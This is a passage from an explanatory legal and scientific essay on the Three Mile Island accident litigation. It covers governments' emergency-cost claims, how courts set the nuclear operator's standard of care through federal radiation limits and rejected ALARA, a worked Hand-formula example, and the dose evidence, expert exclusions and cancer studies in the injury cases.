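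Roughly 40% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final total of about $71 million went on expenses rather than to claimants or the health fund, not counting what the plaintiffs paid their own lawyers. Much of this spending came after the main settlements, while the insurers were fighting about 2,000 injury claims, which they eventually defeated.

### Who pays for the emergency response

Because of the accident, Pennsylvania and its municipalities had also paid overtime to police and other staff, bought emergency supplies, and paid wages to employees who stayed at home. Some of the bills were small. Harrisburg asked the insurers for $4,652.59, and Hershey's volunteer fire company asked for $31 for petrol. The state sued for its own costs, and two townships sued on behalf of every municipality within 100 miles.

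Their main obstacle was the economic loss rule, under which negligence law generally does not compensate financial loss without injury or property damage. If an explosion wrecks a shop, the owner can claim for the building and for the trade lost while it is closed. If the explosion only frightens customers away from the shop next door, its owner may have no claim, even after losing just as much trade.

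Rambo (1982), in *In Re TMI Litigation Governmental Entities Claims*, explained the rule with an example from an Ohio court. When a fire closes a factory, the workers lose wages, suppliers lose orders, a painter loses a contract and a nearby restaurant loses its lunch trade. If all of them could sue, one careless act would create liability with no obvious limit. Pennsylvania's courts had applied the rule strictly, rejecting a boxing manager's claim for his share of the prize money after his fighter was hurt on a bus.

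The governments replied that the operator should be liable even without fault because running a reactor is so dangerous. Rambo answered that this would not help them, because liability without fault still requires harm to a person, land or belongings, and they had claimed none.

They also faced the rule that governments pay for emergency services out of taxes. A government generally cannot recover the cost of fighting a fire from whoever carelessly started it, unless a statute allows it or the government was protecting its own property. Pennsylvania argued that a nuclear accident was different, and that the industry's insurers should bear the cost instead of local taxpayers. Rambo pointed out that dams also collapse, oil refineries catch fire and tank cars of chemicals derail. She thought the legislature should decide whether to make one industry pay for the emergencies it caused. Pennsylvania's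 emergency law covered nuclear accidents but gave the state no right to recover its costs.

The claim for lost property taxes failed because both townships had collected more in the year after the accident than in the year before.

In 1983 the Third Circuit decided that Rambo should not have dismissed the spending claims before anyone had gathered evidence. VanArtsdalen (1983) wrote in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. General Public Utilities Corp* that the governments should have a chance to show that nuclear emergencies differ enough from other industrial accidents for Pennsylvania's courts to treat them differently. They could also try to prove that some of their spending had protected their own buildings.

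Their most inventive argument was that the accident had physically damaged their property. They said radioactive material had drifted over the area and made public buildings temporarily unsafe. If that counted as damage to property or loss of its use, the economic loss rule would no longer bar the claim, and they could also recover the wages of absent staff. VanArtsdalen let them develop this theory but gave no opinion on whether it would succeed. He also noted that the Supreme Court had recently described the accident as one in which "no dangerous radiation was released".

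The theory made the claim depend on the leak, but the governments had spent most of their money because they feared something much worse. If the plant had released no gas, they might have spent just as much on the emergency and had no intrusion to base a claim on.

The townships had also asked the court to declare the plant a public nuisance and order the owners to end the danger. Rambo and the Third Circuit refused. Only the federal government can regulate the radiation safety of a nuclear plant, and only the US Attorney General can sue to enforce the Atomic Energy Act, so a court could not use Pennsylvania's nuisance law to stop a licensed plant on safety grounds. The Third Circuit also declined to create a federal right to damages for nuisance, since Congress had left such questions to state law.

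It is unclear how the revived claims ended, but the governments cannot have received much from the insurers by 1997. The payments in the table leave less than about $2 million of the $42 million in settlements unaccounted for, and some of that may have gone to other claimants.

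## Why fault was judged by radiation released and not by the disaster avoided

The insurers made their early payments without anyone having to decide who was at fault, but the 2,000 or so people who pressed radiation claims into the 1990s needed a ruling on it. The defendants raised the issue first, asking Judge Rambo to end the cases because, they said, they had never fallen below the standard of care. The courts then had to define that standard for a company running a nuclear reactor. They based it on how much radiation had crossed the plant's boundary, rather than on how much a careful operator would have spent on valves, gauges and training, given what a meltdown might do.

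### Federal law displaced Pennsylvania's standard

The defendants argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, Pennsylvania's ordinary test of reasonable care. The plaintiffs had a credible reply, because the 1988 amendments required courts to apply state law unless it was inconsistent with the Price-Anderson Act.

Rambo sided with the defendants on this in February 1994. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court had held that states may decide whether they need a nuclear plant and what its power may cost, but that only the federal government may regulate its radiation safety. Rambo reasoned that a damages award is a kind of regulation, since a company that loses before a jury will change its conduct to avoid losing again. She concluded that a state jury, like a state agency, could not set its own radiation limit.

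*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) was an obstacle for Rambo. A nuclear worker's estate had sued under state law after radioactive material contaminated her and her apartment, and the Supreme Court held that federal safety law did not rule out punitive damages. The justices thought Congress had meant to leave injured people free to use state tort law. Rambo read the case narrowly, saying that it concerned the damages a plaintiff could receive and that the justices had never discussed the standard of care. Her reading is defensible, but it has the odd result that a state may punish a nuclear company under its own law but may not define what counts as carelessness.

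The Third Circuit agreed with her in 1995. Scirica, who wrote the opinion, treated the point as settled by the court's 1991 ruling on the transfer of the cases. He had sat on the 1991 panel and doubted this part of its reasoning in a separate opinion, according to *Regulating the Standard of Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency*, a 1995 comment in the *Energy Law Journal*.

### Limits at the plant boundary

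Scirica chose two sections of the federal radiation regulations in force in 1979, 10 CFR 20.105 and 20.106, which set numerical limits for places outside a plant. Section 20.105 prohibited radiation levels that could give a person who stayed in one spot more than 2 millirem in an hour or 100 millirem in a week. Section 20.106 limited the concentration of radioactive material in the air and water leaving the site, with separate figures for more than 100 isotopes. A company that exceeded either limit breached its duty.

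The plaintiffs argued that these limits applied only to normal operation and that an accident required a different test. Scirica found no support for that in the regulations. He also deferred to the NRC, which had written in 1991 that the limits for normal operation should remain the main guide in emergencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine behind that deference, so a court today could adopt the same reading only by interpreting the regulations itself.

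The defendants argued that a company breached its duty only towards people who had themselves been somewhere radiation exceeded the limits. Their evidence was that this had happened only over Three Mile Island itself, parts of the river and some uninhabited islands, so the litigation would have ended if the court had accepted both the argument and the evidence. Scirica rejected the argument because of how the regulations were worded. Section 20.105 referred to the dose a person would receive "if" continuously present, and section 20.106 applied at the boundary of the area the operator controlled. A release above the limits was therefore a breach whether or not anyone was standing there, and each plaintiff's own exposure mattered only to causation.

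That holding settled the issue of breach without a trial. The defendants had already admitted in their appeal brief that concentrations at the boundary exceeded the section 20.106 limits, though they still disputed section 20.105. The admission did them little harm as long as they could argue that the boundary was the wrong place to measure. McKee's 1999 opinion describes the concession somewhat differently, but the difference did not affect the result, because the test plaintiffs lost that appeal on their proof of dose.

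The plaintiffs won on this issue, and more easily than they would have under ordinary negligence law, because they did not have to show that anyone in the control room or the design office had been careless. An operator that had taken every sensible precaution would still have been in breach if too much xenon had drifted over the river, but gross carelessness that melted the core would not have been a breach if the buildings had held everything in.

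### Why the court rejected ALARA

The plaintiffs had asked for a more demanding standard, known as ALARA. Besides setting numerical limits, the 1979 regulations required operators to make every reasonable effort to keep radiation releases "as low as is reasonably achievable". What was reasonably achievable depended on the state of technology and on the cost of improvements relative to their benefit to public health. An appendix gave numerical design guides far below the section 20.106 limits, and meeting them was conclusive proof of compliance with ALARA.

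Rambo had combined all this into three tiers. Releases below the design guides could not lead to liability, and releases above the section 20.106 limits were a breach. For releases in between, a jury would decide whether the defendants had used their best efforts to reduce the release. Both sides objected to her scheme, and Scirica removed the middle tier.

Scirica declined to make ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, part of the duty of care. He did so partly because the NRC had written that its numerical design guides were "not to be construed as radiation protection standards". That sentence supports him less than he suggested, because it describes the figures in the appendix. The general instruction to make every reasonable effort appeared elsewhere, in the same part of the regulations as the limits he adopted. Scirica acknowledged some ambiguity in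 the regulatory history but did not find it persuasive. He added that no court seemed to have applied ALARA as part of the duty of care.

Scirica's better reason was that jurors applying ALARA would end up setting permissible radiation levels and judging the safety procedures of nuclear plants, which was the NRC's job. Rambo had observed that ALARA amounts to a negligence standard when jurors apply it, and it closely resembles the Hand formula. Juries could reach different answers about similar plants, and an operator acting in good faith could not know beforehand whether it had done enough. The NRC could still cite operators for ignoring ALARA.

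Once the court had removed ALARA, nobody deciding breach had to compare the cost of a better valve or better training with the risk of a meltdown. The federal limits made it irrelevant whether the operator should have spent more because the containment might have failed, so Scirica did not consider and reject that argument. The 1995 duty ruling is therefore no authority for or against counting an unrealised catastrophe when judging breach.

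Under Judge Rambo's three tiers, an accident that released less radiation than the design guides allowed would have created no liability, however close the containment came to breaking. Even a standard of keeping releases "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) would have raised the question of the avoided disaster only in part, because it was also about releases.

### The calculation that no court made

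The Hand formula shows what the courts left out. Suppose that better training and a gauge showing the valve's true position would together have removed a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of core damage. Suppose also that the containment would fail in 1 of every 100 such accidents. Both probabilities are invented. For the loss if the containment failed, take $15 billion, the top of the range of average losses that congressional auditors estimated for American plants in 1986. The avoided catastrophe then adds this much to the expected loss each year:

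1/1,000 × 1/100 × $15 billion = $150,000

The roughly $71 million that the insurers paid is an imperfect measure, but it can stand in for the harm of a contained accident:

1/1,000 × $71 million = $71,000

The total is $221,000 a year. If the training and the gauge cost $100,000 a year, an operator that went without them was negligent if the court counts the catastrophe, but not if it counts only the kind of harm that occurred. The two methods give different verdicts for any cost between $71,000 and $221,000.

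| Inputs | Catastrophe | Contained accident | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $150,000 | $71,000 | $221,000 |
| Containment fails 1 time in 10 | $1,500,000 | $71,000 | $1,571,000 |
| Containment fails 1 time in 1,000 | $15,000 | $71,000 | $86,000 |
| Core damage once in 10,000 years | $15,000 | $7,100 | $22,100 |
| Catastrophe costs $150 billion | $1,500,000 | $71,000 | $1,571,000 |
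| Catastrophe counted only up to the 1979 liability cap of $560 million | $5,600 | $71,000 | $76,600 |

The chance of core damage raises or lowers the expected losses from the contained accident and the catastrophe by the same proportion, so the two sides could disagree about it without affecting which is larger. The strength of the containment matters much more. If the catastrophe would cause a $15 billion loss, its expected loss is larger once the containment would fail more than about 1 time in 210. The Kemeny commission's "highly probable" could mean that the containment would hold 95% of the time, which would make the catastrophe's expected loss larger, or 99.9%, which would make the contained accident's larger.

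The size of the loss is just as uncertain. An internal Federal Insurance Administration study estimated that a serious accident at Three Mile Island would cause $16.8 billion in property damage within 20 miles, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear regulation* concluded in 1987 that a catastrophic accident at any of 115 of the 119 plants could cost far more than the liability limit. Early 1990s estimates of nuclear power's cost to society differed by several orders of magnitude, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *What is the cost of a reactor accident?*. Raising the loss from $1.5 billion to $150 billion raises the catastrophe's share of the sum from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Because experts disagreed so widely, a jury could have justified almost any verdict, which gives some support to Scirica's worry about juries.

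The operator also had its own reason to avoid core damage. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing its $700 million reactor is an expected loss of $700,000 a year, more than three times the $221,000. A well-run company would have paid for the gauge to protect its own property.

Counting the harm of a possible catastrophe matters most for precautions that protect only the public. Suppose strengthening the containment cut its chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This would not save the reactor or prevent an evacuation, but it would avoid an expected $75,000 a year in catastrophic harm. A court that counted only the harm from contained accidents would value it at zero.

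The Hand formula weighs the losses a defendant should have foreseen before the accident, not just those that occurred. A defendant might answer that plaintiffs can rely only on the risk that hurt them. That argument would be fair against someone who tripped over a hose in the car park, but weak against a family that fled because it feared a large release. No Three Mile Island court had to choose between these positions.

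### Fixed limits as a test of fault

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that a company can know in advance whether it is complying. Scirica quoted a judge in a nuclear worker's case who thought that in such a technical field, a utility deserved to be told clearly how to avoid liability. The limits also came from experts. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, said in 1960 that its limits were conservative and that it would have chosen lower ones had it thought them practical. Regulators had already weighed safety against cost, and Scirica saw no reason for jurors to do it again. A limit also helps plaintiffs, because outsiders have difficulty proving carelessness inside a nuclear plant.

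The experts who set the radiation limits were deciding how much radiation the public could tolerate, so their limits don't settle how much an operator should spend to make a meltdown less likely. This hardly matters for routine discharges, because a plant that keeps its releases low is doing what the public needs. In an accident, however, the size of the release depends partly on luck. If the auxiliary building at Three Mile Island had been better sealed, the operators would have made the same mistakes and melted the same fuel, but there might have been no breach of duty.

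*Regulating the Standard of Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency*, published while the appeal was pending, argues that courts should judge an emergency by its events and not by limits written for normal operation. It defends ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") against the charge that it is vague. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a federal research centre, gave NRC inspectors one-day courses on ALARA and kept a database of ways to apply it. The comment also draws on papers from a 1974 seminar of radiation scientists in Yugoslavia. Two American officials argued there that people accept some exposure in return for electricity, but a reactor in an emergency generates little or none, so very little exposure is justified.

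That is a good argument for stricter limits during accidents. It does less for near-catastrophes, because it still concerns radiation that gets out.

The NRC, at least, could penalise the conduct itself. It fined the plant's operator $155,000 for breaking NRC regulations and the plant's technical specifications. Officials had wanted a fine of $725,000, but the law then limited fines to $25,000 a month.

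### McMunn and the limits of borrowing other rules

To judge conduct without letting juries set safety levels, a court could have used more specific federal rules, such as the conditions in a plant's licence. The Third Circuit made that much harder in *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc.* (2017), in which more than seventy people blamed their cancers on uranium from a nuclear fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The factory had operated from about 1953 to 1983, next to a steel mill and close to homes.

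The plaintiffs had striking evidence of bad conduct. According to a 1972 company memo, the Atomic Energy Commission had called the company the worst offender against its rules over the years. A 1974 memo described "gross irresponsibility" in the loss of uranium. The plaintiffs also relied on a 1969 licence condition that capped discharges from the roof stacks at 100 times the section 20.106 limits, and they said the factory had exceeded even that.

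The Third Circuit held that the licence condition created no duty to the neighbours. It was meant to help the regulator check that concentrations at the edge of the roof, where the restricted area ended, stayed within the section 20.106 limits. Only a violation at the roof edge would be a breach of duty, and the plaintiffs had no expert who could work out the concentration there from readings taken at the stacks. Their lawyers tried to calculate it using a dilution factor from a 1968 document, but the court said such calculations were for experts. The plaintiffs lost on both breach and causation.

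In *McMunn*, the court also required the plaintiffs to show that average concentrations over a full year had exceeded the limit. The regulation said that concentrations "may be averaged" over up to a year, and the judges held that this choice belonged to the regulator. A yearly average is a sensible measure for a factory that runs for decades, but an accidental release may last only days, and averaging it over a year could bring it below the limit. In the 1990s, the Three Mile Island defendants conceded that they had breached the same section. After *McMunn*, a company in their position would probably check its yearly average before conceding. A company would find it harder to use averaging to escape the old hourly and weekly limits in section 20.105, but the Three Mile Island parties never resolved whether the accident had exceeded them.

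### The proposal to abolish ALARA

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. The model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The order said that these approaches lacked a sound scientific basis and produced irrational results, according to the American Institute of Physics. It directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

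The NRC (2026) proposed on 1 July to keep the existing dose limits and remove ALARA. It would set thresholds and require more protective measures as doses approached the limits. The agency objects to "excessive subjectivity" in the current rules and expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it was eliminating "unnecessary ambiguity", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. Scirica raised similar objections to letting juries apply ALARA, but the NRC is now objecting to its own use of the principle.

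Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. Critics say the NRC's plan discards this principle while accepting the science behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the fundamental science of the linear model in the same proposal. The ALARA change was still a proposal on 18 September, when senators questioned in a letter whether the NRC had assessed how this and 26 other rule changes would together affect safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

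Abolishing ALARA would change little in lawsuits governed by the 1995 duty ruling, because plaintiffs in those cases already cannot use it to prove a breach. But that ruling left the NRC, rather than juries, to apply ALARA. If the NRC gives it up, neither will apply a general test of reasonable effort to releases below the limits.

The proposal could also affect plaintiffs more directly, because the NRC would allow case-by-case exceptions to its public dose limits, with added controls. The court adopted the 1979 limits as the standard of care, and those limits also made exceptions for releases the regulator had authorised. If courts treat the new exceptions the same way, permission for a higher public dose at one site would also raise the level at which its neighbours could prove a breach.

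## Proving how much radiation each person received

The defendants had conceded that more radiation crossed the plant's boundary than federal limits allowed, so the main dispute in the injury cases was causation. Each plaintiff had to show that the radiation had reached them and had caused their tumour. This was hard because cancer is common and doctors usually cannot tell a tumour that radiation caused from one that it didn't. The NRC's investigators put an American's chance of dying of cancer from all other causes at about one in seven. Doctors can say only that a larger dose makes radiation a more likely cause, and the two sides disagreed about the dose by a factor of more than a hundred.

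### Two accounts of the dose

Rambo (1996) reviewed the official radiation estimates in *In Re TMI Litigation Consolidated Proceedings* before dismissing the claims. For comparison, the average American receives about 360 millirem a year, mostly from natural sources such as radon, with most of the rest from medical procedures.

| Who made the estimate | Dose |
|---|---|
| Group from three federal agencies, May 1979 | Highest cumulative dose off the site: 83 millirem |
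| Task group of the Kemeny commission, 1979 | 20 to 70 millirem for about 260 people, about 50 for one person on a nearby island, probably under 20 for everyone else |
| NRC's special inquiry, 1980 | Average of 1.4 millirem across about two million people; highest below 100 |
| Pennsylvania Department of Health, for 34,000 people within five miles | Highest likely dose 80 millirem; highest possible 165 |
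| Defendants' expert, for nine of the ten test plaintiffs | 75 millirem for one; 25 or less for the other eight |
| Plaintiffs | At least 10,000 millirem (10 rem) for each test plaintiff |

The federal group expected the accident to cause 0.7 additional fatal cancers among the two million people within 50 miles, over their whole lives.

Most of these figures depended on dosimeters, small devices that the operator and the state had placed around the area to record radiation. Officials also looked for radioactive material in food and in people. The most contaminated milk they found came from a goat, and it had one three-hundredth of the iodine level at which the Food and Drug Administration would have wanted cows taken off the pasture. The agency found no radioactive material from the reactor in 377 food samples. Body scans of more than 700 residents also found none from the accident.

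The plaintiffs thought the official figures had missed the main release. According to the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999), they believed that hydrogen had blown a large amount of unfiltered gas out of the plant on the first afternoon, in one or more bursts. In their account, the gas formed a dense, narrow plume that drifted between the dosimeters and touched down on high ground. A 1984 review for the Public Health Fund gave them some support for distrusting the official figures, because it criticised how officials had worked out individual doses. The plaintiffs then hired experts to carry out many of the tests the review recommended.

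A larger release alone could not account for the doses the plaintiffs claimed. John Daniel, the defendants' engineer, calculated that 8.6 million curies of gas had escaped (the curie is a unit of radioactivity), more than three times the NRC inquiry's estimate. Richard Webb, one of the plaintiffs' experts, put the release at 106 million curies, about twelve times Daniel's figure. The defendants' highest dose estimate for a test plaintiff was 75 millirem. Multiplying that by twelve gives 900 millirem, less than a tenth of what the plaintiffs claimed. For the plaintiffs' doses to be right, the plume would also have had to stay unusually concentrated and reach people without reaching the dosimeters.

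### How large a dose a plaintiff needed

The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body, had developed a method for turning a dose into odds, called the probability of causation. Suppose that 100 people in a large group would get a certain cancer anyway, and that a dose of radiation to the whole group raises the number to 120. The excess relative risk (ERR) is 20 divided by 100, or 0.2. Nobody can say which 20 people owe their cancer to radiation, but the chance for any one of the 120 is 20/120, or about 17%. In general:

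probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR)

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The formula gives a probability above 50% only when the excess relative risk (ERR) is above 1, so the dose must more than double the person's risk.

*Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities*, a later paper about studies like those at Three Mile Island, allows a rough estimate of how much risk a rem adds. According to the paper, scientists in about 1990 would have expected a dose of 10 to 25 millirem to raise the risk to less than 1.0005 times normal. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the excess relative risk (ERR) is at most 0.02 per rem. The ERR also varies by type of cancer. Long-term studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors suggest about 0.005 per rem for solid tumours taken together and, at high doses, about 0.05 per rem for leukaemia.

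| Dose | Solid tumours (0.005 per rem) | Upper limit for cancer in general (0.02 per rem) | Leukaemia (0.05 per rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 rem | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 rem | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 100 rem | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Dose that gives 50% | 200 rem | 50 rem | 20 rem |

These figures are rough. For leukaemia, risk climbs more slowly at low doses than at high ones, so the last column overstates the plaintiffs' case at 0.1 and 10 rem. Risk also depends on age, and children's thyroids are especially sensitive. Three of the ten test plaintiffs had leukaemia and three had thyroid tumours; the others had cancers of the bone, breast, ovary and bladder. The formula can understate radiation's part because it counts only additional cancers, leaving out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of radiation.

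Even so, the table shows that the plaintiffs had to prove their experts' higher dose figures, of 100 rem or more. They had no chance at the official doses, and most would still have fallen well short of even odds at 10 rem, the minimum their lawyers had adopted.

Rambo had treated 10 rem as the legal minimum dose for every plaintiff. She reasoned that scientists had not directly observed extra cancers below that dose, so any link was speculative and no rational jury could find that radiation was the more likely cause. The Third Circuit rejected this minimum. Scientists estimate the risk of low doses from the effects of higher ones, and they generally assume that no dose is entirely safe. The judges thought it made no sense to treat 10 rem as risky but 9.99 rem as safe. They pointed to the probability of causation as a method that needs no minimum dose, though they did not decide whether a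 court should admit an opinion based on it.

They were right that Rambo had misread the science, but the correction did little to help the plaintiffs. Radiation can cause cancer at 1 rem without being the more likely cause of any particular cancer. At that dose, the formula gives a probability of about 5% that radiation was the cause, even for leukaemia.

The same arithmetic means a few real deaths can go uncompensated. If the official estimate of 0.7 deaths is right, there is about an even chance that the accident killed at least one person. Nobody could identify that person, and the family could not have won a lawsuit.

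### What went wrong with the experts' evidence

Before a federal jury hears a scientific expert, the judge has to decide whether the evidence is reliable enough. The hearing on that question is called a Daubert hearing, after the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The judge considers, among other things, whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. The evidence also has to help answer a question in the case. The judge is supposed to decide whether an expert's opinion has good grounds, not which side's expert is right.

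Rambo held these hearings in November 1995 and in February and March 1996. She found most of the plaintiffs' experts well qualified but many of their methods unreliable.

After the first round of hearings, Webb left a voicemail for the defendants' lawyers taking back his testimony. Rambo let the plaintiffs replace him with David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer. Lochbaum thought that significantly more than 10 million curies had escaped, but he did not believe there was evidence of a blowout. He said that if one had happened, it had lasted minutes, while Webb had said more than two hours. Rambo decided that Lochbaum's evidence would be useful only if someone else could show that a large amount of radiation had escaped.

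Ignaz Vergeiner, a meteorologist at the University of Innsbruck, argued that hills and a layer of warm air had kept the radioactive gas from spreading out as standard computer models predicted. He illustrated this with a series of sketches he called a plume "movie" and with a video of dye moving through a tank of water. He admitted that the sketches were a hypothesis and that the tank could not reproduce the weather during the accident. His figures for the size of the release came from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

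His theory produced one number that could be checked, an estimated dose of 200 millirem in three hours at Middletown. The dosimeter there had recorded 9.1 millirem in a month, and his only explanation for the difference was that he distrusted dosimeters. Rambo would have let him testify only about the weather.

Two scientists estimated radiation doses from damage to trees. James Gunckel, a retired Rutgers botanist, had spent twenty years exposing plants to known doses of radiation at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He found more than 80 damaged spruces, pines and maples up to 15 miles from Three Mile Island, and concluded from the damage that people had received 300 to 1,000 rem. Vladimir Shevchenko, a Russian geneticist who had studied forests around Chernobyl, used a similar method and estimated that the trees had received 200 to 1,000 rem.

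The Third Circuit was more accepting of these methods than Rambo had been. It thought a scientist with Gunckel's experience could reasonably infer a dose from a damaged tree after ruling out insects and disease, as he had. But it upheld the exclusion of his evidence because his results "fly in the face of reality". Gunckel testified that 360 rem is officially the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. Nobody near the plant had died that way, and no doctor or hospital had reported a case of radiation sickness.

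That answer is convincing for a dose of 300 rem but would not have been for 10 rem, which makes nobody visibly ill. The experts hurt the plaintiffs' case by claiming far higher doses than the lawyers' theory required.

Gennady Kozubov, a Russian forestry scientist, measured growth rings in wood from the area around the plant. He found that spruces had grown unusually little in 1979 and unusually fast in 1980, and estimated that the trees had received about 50 to 200 rem. But weather also affects growth, and he testified that he would never conclude from rings alone that radiation was the cause. At Chernobyl he had also studied seeds, needles and shoots, which nobody had done in Pennsylvania. His formula for estimating the dose needed a figure for how local trees respond to a known dose, and he didn't have one.

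Fifteen years after the accident, Galina Snigiryova, who ran a laboratory in Moscow, counted dicentrics, abnormal chromosomes that radiation produces, in blood from 29 residents chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers. She found about 2 per 1,000 cells, ten times the rate in a comparison group from Moscow. Counting dicentrics is an accepted way to estimate a radiation dose, but it works best within about a year of exposure because the damaged cells die off.

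Shevchenko tried to correct for the delay by multiplying the counts by six to eight, which gave doses of 60 to 200 rem. He later changed the multiplier to five and then to two or three, but left the doses unchanged. The right multiplier depends heavily on how fast the cells disappear. If half disappear every three years, the slowest rate the court cited, 1 in 32 is left after fifteen years. If half disappear every year, as Snigiryova estimated for dicentrics, about 1 in 33,000 is left.

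Both scientists agreed that it would have been better to test for translocations, a kind of chromosome damage that stays in the blood for decades. They had started that test by early 1996, but the deadline for expert reports had been March 1995. Rambo refused to hear the results, though she wrote that she would probably have admitted them if the plaintiffs had produced them at the November hearings.

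Bruce Molholt, a toxicologist, gave each test plaintiff up to three points on each of six factors, including distance from the plant, symptoms during the accident, damaged trees nearby and age at diagnosis. The cutoff was nine points out of 18, and all ten plaintiffs scored ten or more. His report said the factors did not count equally, but he testified that he had generally tried to weigh them equally. He said that in borderline cases he would "reach into my basket of tricks" for a factor that deserved extra weight. The Third Circuit called the method purely subjective because only Molholt could have repeated it.

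The remaining experts had similar problems:

| Expert | Evidence | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Armentrout and Victor Neuwirth | Radioactivity in soil in 1994 and 1995, projected back to 1979 | A laboratory found mostly natural material, plus caesium that could have come from bomb tests or Chernobyl |
| Olga Tarasenko | Weakened immune systems in 19 residents | She ruled out other causes from summaries by the lawyers' staff, without medical records |
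| Sigmund Zakrzewski | Opinion that radiation had caused the test plaintiffs' tumours | He relied on the lawyers' summary sheets and on the other experts |
| Theodor Sterling | High cancer rates among garment workers, schoolchildren and others | The plaintiffs' consultants chose the groups and included people they knew had cancer |
| Douglas Crawford-Brown | Overall estimate of more than 100 rem | He assumed that the other experts were right |

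Rambo would still have let Shevchenko tell a jury that the damaged trees resembled those he had seen in the Soviet Union, and report the chromosome counts. But she dismissed the claims because no remaining witness could say how much radiation anyone had received.

### What the cancer studies found

If large doses had reached people, cancer should eventually have become more common where the plume went. Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University looked for such an increase in *Cancer Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* (1990). The Public Health Fund commissioned the study with money from the settlement, not from the nuclear industry's own research budget.

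Researchers divided the area within ten miles of the plant into small tracts and collected 5,493 cancer cases from hospital records for 1975 to 1985. They then used plant and weather data to estimate which tracts had received more radioactive gas. They put the average dose at about 10 millirem and the maximum at about 100. Adult leukaemia and childhood cancers as a group, which they expected radiation to affect first, showed no link with the accident. Childhood leukaemia was higher in the more exposed tracts, but there were only four cases.

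Lung cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma did rise with estimated exposure, but Hatch and her colleagues doubted that the accident was the reason. They could adjust for smoking only indirectly, and lung cancer was also more common where natural background radiation was higher, which suggests that the tracts differed in some other way. They concluded that the results were not convincing evidence of harm.

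Steven Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, reanalysed the same data for the plaintiffs and published his results in 1997. He compared how closely cancer rates before and after the accident followed estimated exposure. This was a sensible way to allow for lasting differences between tracts, such as heavy smoking, which should have raised rates in both periods. He found that cancer, including lung cancer and leukaemia, had increased more in the tracts under the plume than elsewhere. He thought this fitted the claim that doses had been much higher than officials believed.

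Rambo called Wing's study "only marginally scientifically reliable" but admitted most of it as evidence. She excluded the part on lung cancer because the data ended six years after the accident, and the defendants' expert said such tumours take ten to fifteen years to appear. Wing had used a period of four to eight years, based on data from uranium miners. The Third Circuit held that a jury should have decided between the two estimates. The error did not change the result, because Wing had assumed high doses and the plaintiffs had no admissible evidence of high doses. He had testified that if the doses were as low as Hatch's, he could not say that the accident had caused the extra cancers.

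Rambo also excluded a second study, in which Wing found about 490 more deaths than expected in the five surrounding counties in 1980. Wing had no dose estimates for that study and agreed that he could not attribute the deaths to radiation.

Hatch and Wing disagree about what to believe when a study finds more cancer than the measured dose can explain. *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* explains Wing's side well. At the official doses, scientists expected risk to rise by less than 0.05%, or fewer than three extra cases among all 5,493. No study could detect an increase that small. Anyone certain of the official doses would therefore have had to attribute any increase the study found to something other than radiation, so the study could never have produced evidence of harm.

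That is a fair criticism of treating the study as a test of the official account, but it doesn't mean the extra cancers show high doses. If each rem raises cancer risk by 2%, a 20% increase would take 10 rem, at least 400 times the average that Hatch's group estimated for the area near the plant. Differences in smoking, or in how carefully doctors looked for cancer after the accident, could produce an increase that large without any radiation. AP reported that Wing conceded he had not proved larger releases but saw little else that could explain the pattern.

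After the litigation had ended, Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a longer study, *Long-Term Follow-Up of the Residents of the Three Mile Island Accident Area* (2003), which traced deaths up to 1998 among 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. Overall, these people died of cancer about as often as others in the region. But men with estimated maximum doses of 20 millirem or more died of cancers of the blood and lymph system about two and a half times as often as men with the lowest doses. The trend across the dose groups was not statistically significant. Talbott's group found no consistent evidence that the accident had affected mortality but did not rule out an effect on particular cancers.

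Later work has done little to settle the question. The review *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* notes small increases in lung cancer and leukaemia and more thyroid cancer than expected in nearby counties, with no clear connection to the accident. It gives residents' highest dose as 85 millirem.

*Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* defends the blood evidence and cites hundreds of residents' reports of symptoms such as hair loss, nausea and reddened skin. But it accepts that gamma doses were no larger than about a year's background radiation, and it proposes a different physical explanation for blood tests that seemed to show nearly 100 rem. Although the paper is sympathetic to the plaintiffs, it contradicts the central part of their case, which blamed gamma rays from a dense plume.

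### Ten test cases and 1,990 others

Trying more than 2,000 cases one at a time would have taken decades. In 1993 the plaintiffs proposed a first trial of twelve typical plaintiffs, six picked by each side, which they hoped would lead to a settlement of the rest. The defendants objected that it would resolve only those twelve cases, but Judge Rambo adopted the plan. After one of the defendants' picks withdrew, she let the defendants remove one of the plaintiffs' picks, which left ten.

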